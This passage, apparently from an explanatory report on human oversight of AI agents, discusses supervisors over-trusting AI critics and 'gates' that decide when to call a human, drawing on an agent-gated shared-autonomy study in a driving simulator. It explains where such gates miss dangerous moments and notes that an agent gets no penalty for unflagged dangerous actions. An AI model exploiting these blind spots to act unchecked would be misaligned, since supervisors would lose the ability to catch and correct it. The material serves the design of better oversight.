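Giving supervisors an automated assistant creates a different risk, that they will trust it too much. In *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025), people looked for defects in games, some with help from an AI. The help generally made them more accurate. But when the AI judged a case wrongly, people who had its help were right only 20.3% of the time, compared with 32.2% for people working alone. People given relevant knowledge as well as the AI's help were right 27.4% of the time.

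These testers were looking for faults in the game itself, but an automated critic could mislead a supervisor in the same way. This is more likely if the critic shares the agent's weaknesses, as the one in Gemini Plays Pokémon did.

### Deciding when to call the person

A program can also watch the agent and call the person only when the agent seems to need help. Such a program, called a *gate*, decides only whether a person should step in, unlike a blocker, which decides what to do about a dangerous move.

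A simple gate calls for a person when the agent is unsure what to do. Another gate learns from past interventions and calls when a person would probably have stepped in. In *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, Xue, An and Yan show that both can fail on one drive in the MetaDrive simulator. The car was heading the wrong way at two points, but the uncertainty gate was unlikely to call at the first. An agent can become familiar with a dangerous place after a few visits without learning to handle it. The gate trained on past interventions was likely to call later, when the car was safe, perhaps because people had been overcautious near hazards.

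Xue and colleagues instead train a gate on people's opinions of its calls:

1. The gate estimates the long-term value of calling and of not calling, and calls if calling is worth more.
2. The person judges whether the situation really needed them.
3. The person drives for a short, fixed number of steps.
4. The person says whether this stretch of driving went better than the previous one.
5. The gate learns from both judgments, and the driving agent receives −1 for its last action before the call.

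The agent gets a reward of 0 for its other actions and doesn't copy the person's driving, so a clumsy driver won't teach it bad habits. The person can also judge a decision after the agent makes it, which is easier than choosing in an instant whether to intervene.

The researchers tested this with students who had little or no experience of the simulator. They added random delays and speed changes to make the car harder to control. They trained agents with every method in the table for 20,000 steps, then tested them without human help. The safety cost counts collisions and times the car left the road.

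| Who decides when the person drives | Steps that needed the person | Safety cost in training | Successful test drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person, using proxy value propagation | 20,000 | 64 | 17% |
| The person, using a method called RLIF | 20,000 | 63 | 19% |
| A gate based on uncertainty | 17,300 | 55 | 0% |
| A gate that predicts failure from past interventions | 9,400 | 66 | 0% |
| A gate that calls when the predicted value is low | 12,900 | 74 | 6% |
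| The gate trained on people's opinions | 7,900 | 51 | 40% |

The new gate needed the person for about 40% of the steps and produced the best driver, but that driver still failed most of its tests. Proxy value propagation had reached 86% in Peng and colleagues' experiments, where people had practised first and the controls worked normally. The gate's advantage may therefore be smaller when the supervisor drives well.

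These methods also trained their driving agents differently, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the gate. Xue and colleagues came closer to isolating it in a test with simulated robots, where they kept their own way of training the agent and changed only the gate. Trained networks stood in for the human. In a walking task, the average score was 118 with their gate, 18 with the uncertainty gate and 6 with the gate that predicted failure. In an easier hopping task, all three gates worked fairly well.

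People also found the new gate less tiring. On a scale up to 5, they rated the concentration it required at 1.6, compared with 4.5 for proxy value propagation. They rated their anxiety at 2.0, compared with 3.5. But sessions lasted no more than 30 minutes, about as long as Bainbridge thought a person could stay attentive, so the survey can't show whether the gate would help someone supervise effectively for a whole day.

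A gate's misses matter more because the person has stopped watching. A mistake gets corrected only if the gate calls and the person then responds in time:

chance of a correction = chance the gate calls × chance the person responds in time

If the gate catches 90% of dangerous moments and the person handles 80% of the calls, only 72% of those moments get corrected. Making the gate call more often would catch more of them, but people might handle a smaller share of the calls if they start to ignore false alarms. That share may already be low, since someone who hasn't been watching has to work out what is happening before they can help. If that takes three seconds in a game running at 60 frames per second, the gate has to call at least 180 frames before the last moment when a correction would help. Pausing the game would solve this, but it isn't possible on a public server.

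A missed call also affects what the agent and the gate learn. The agent receives 0 for a dangerous action that the gate doesn't flag, the same as for a safe one, so nothing discourages it from repeating the action. The person judges only the calls the gate makes, so the gate can learn about a miss only indirectly, from its predictions of what people would prefer. Someone using a gate like this should therefore review some of the play it didn't flag, including stretches chosen at random.
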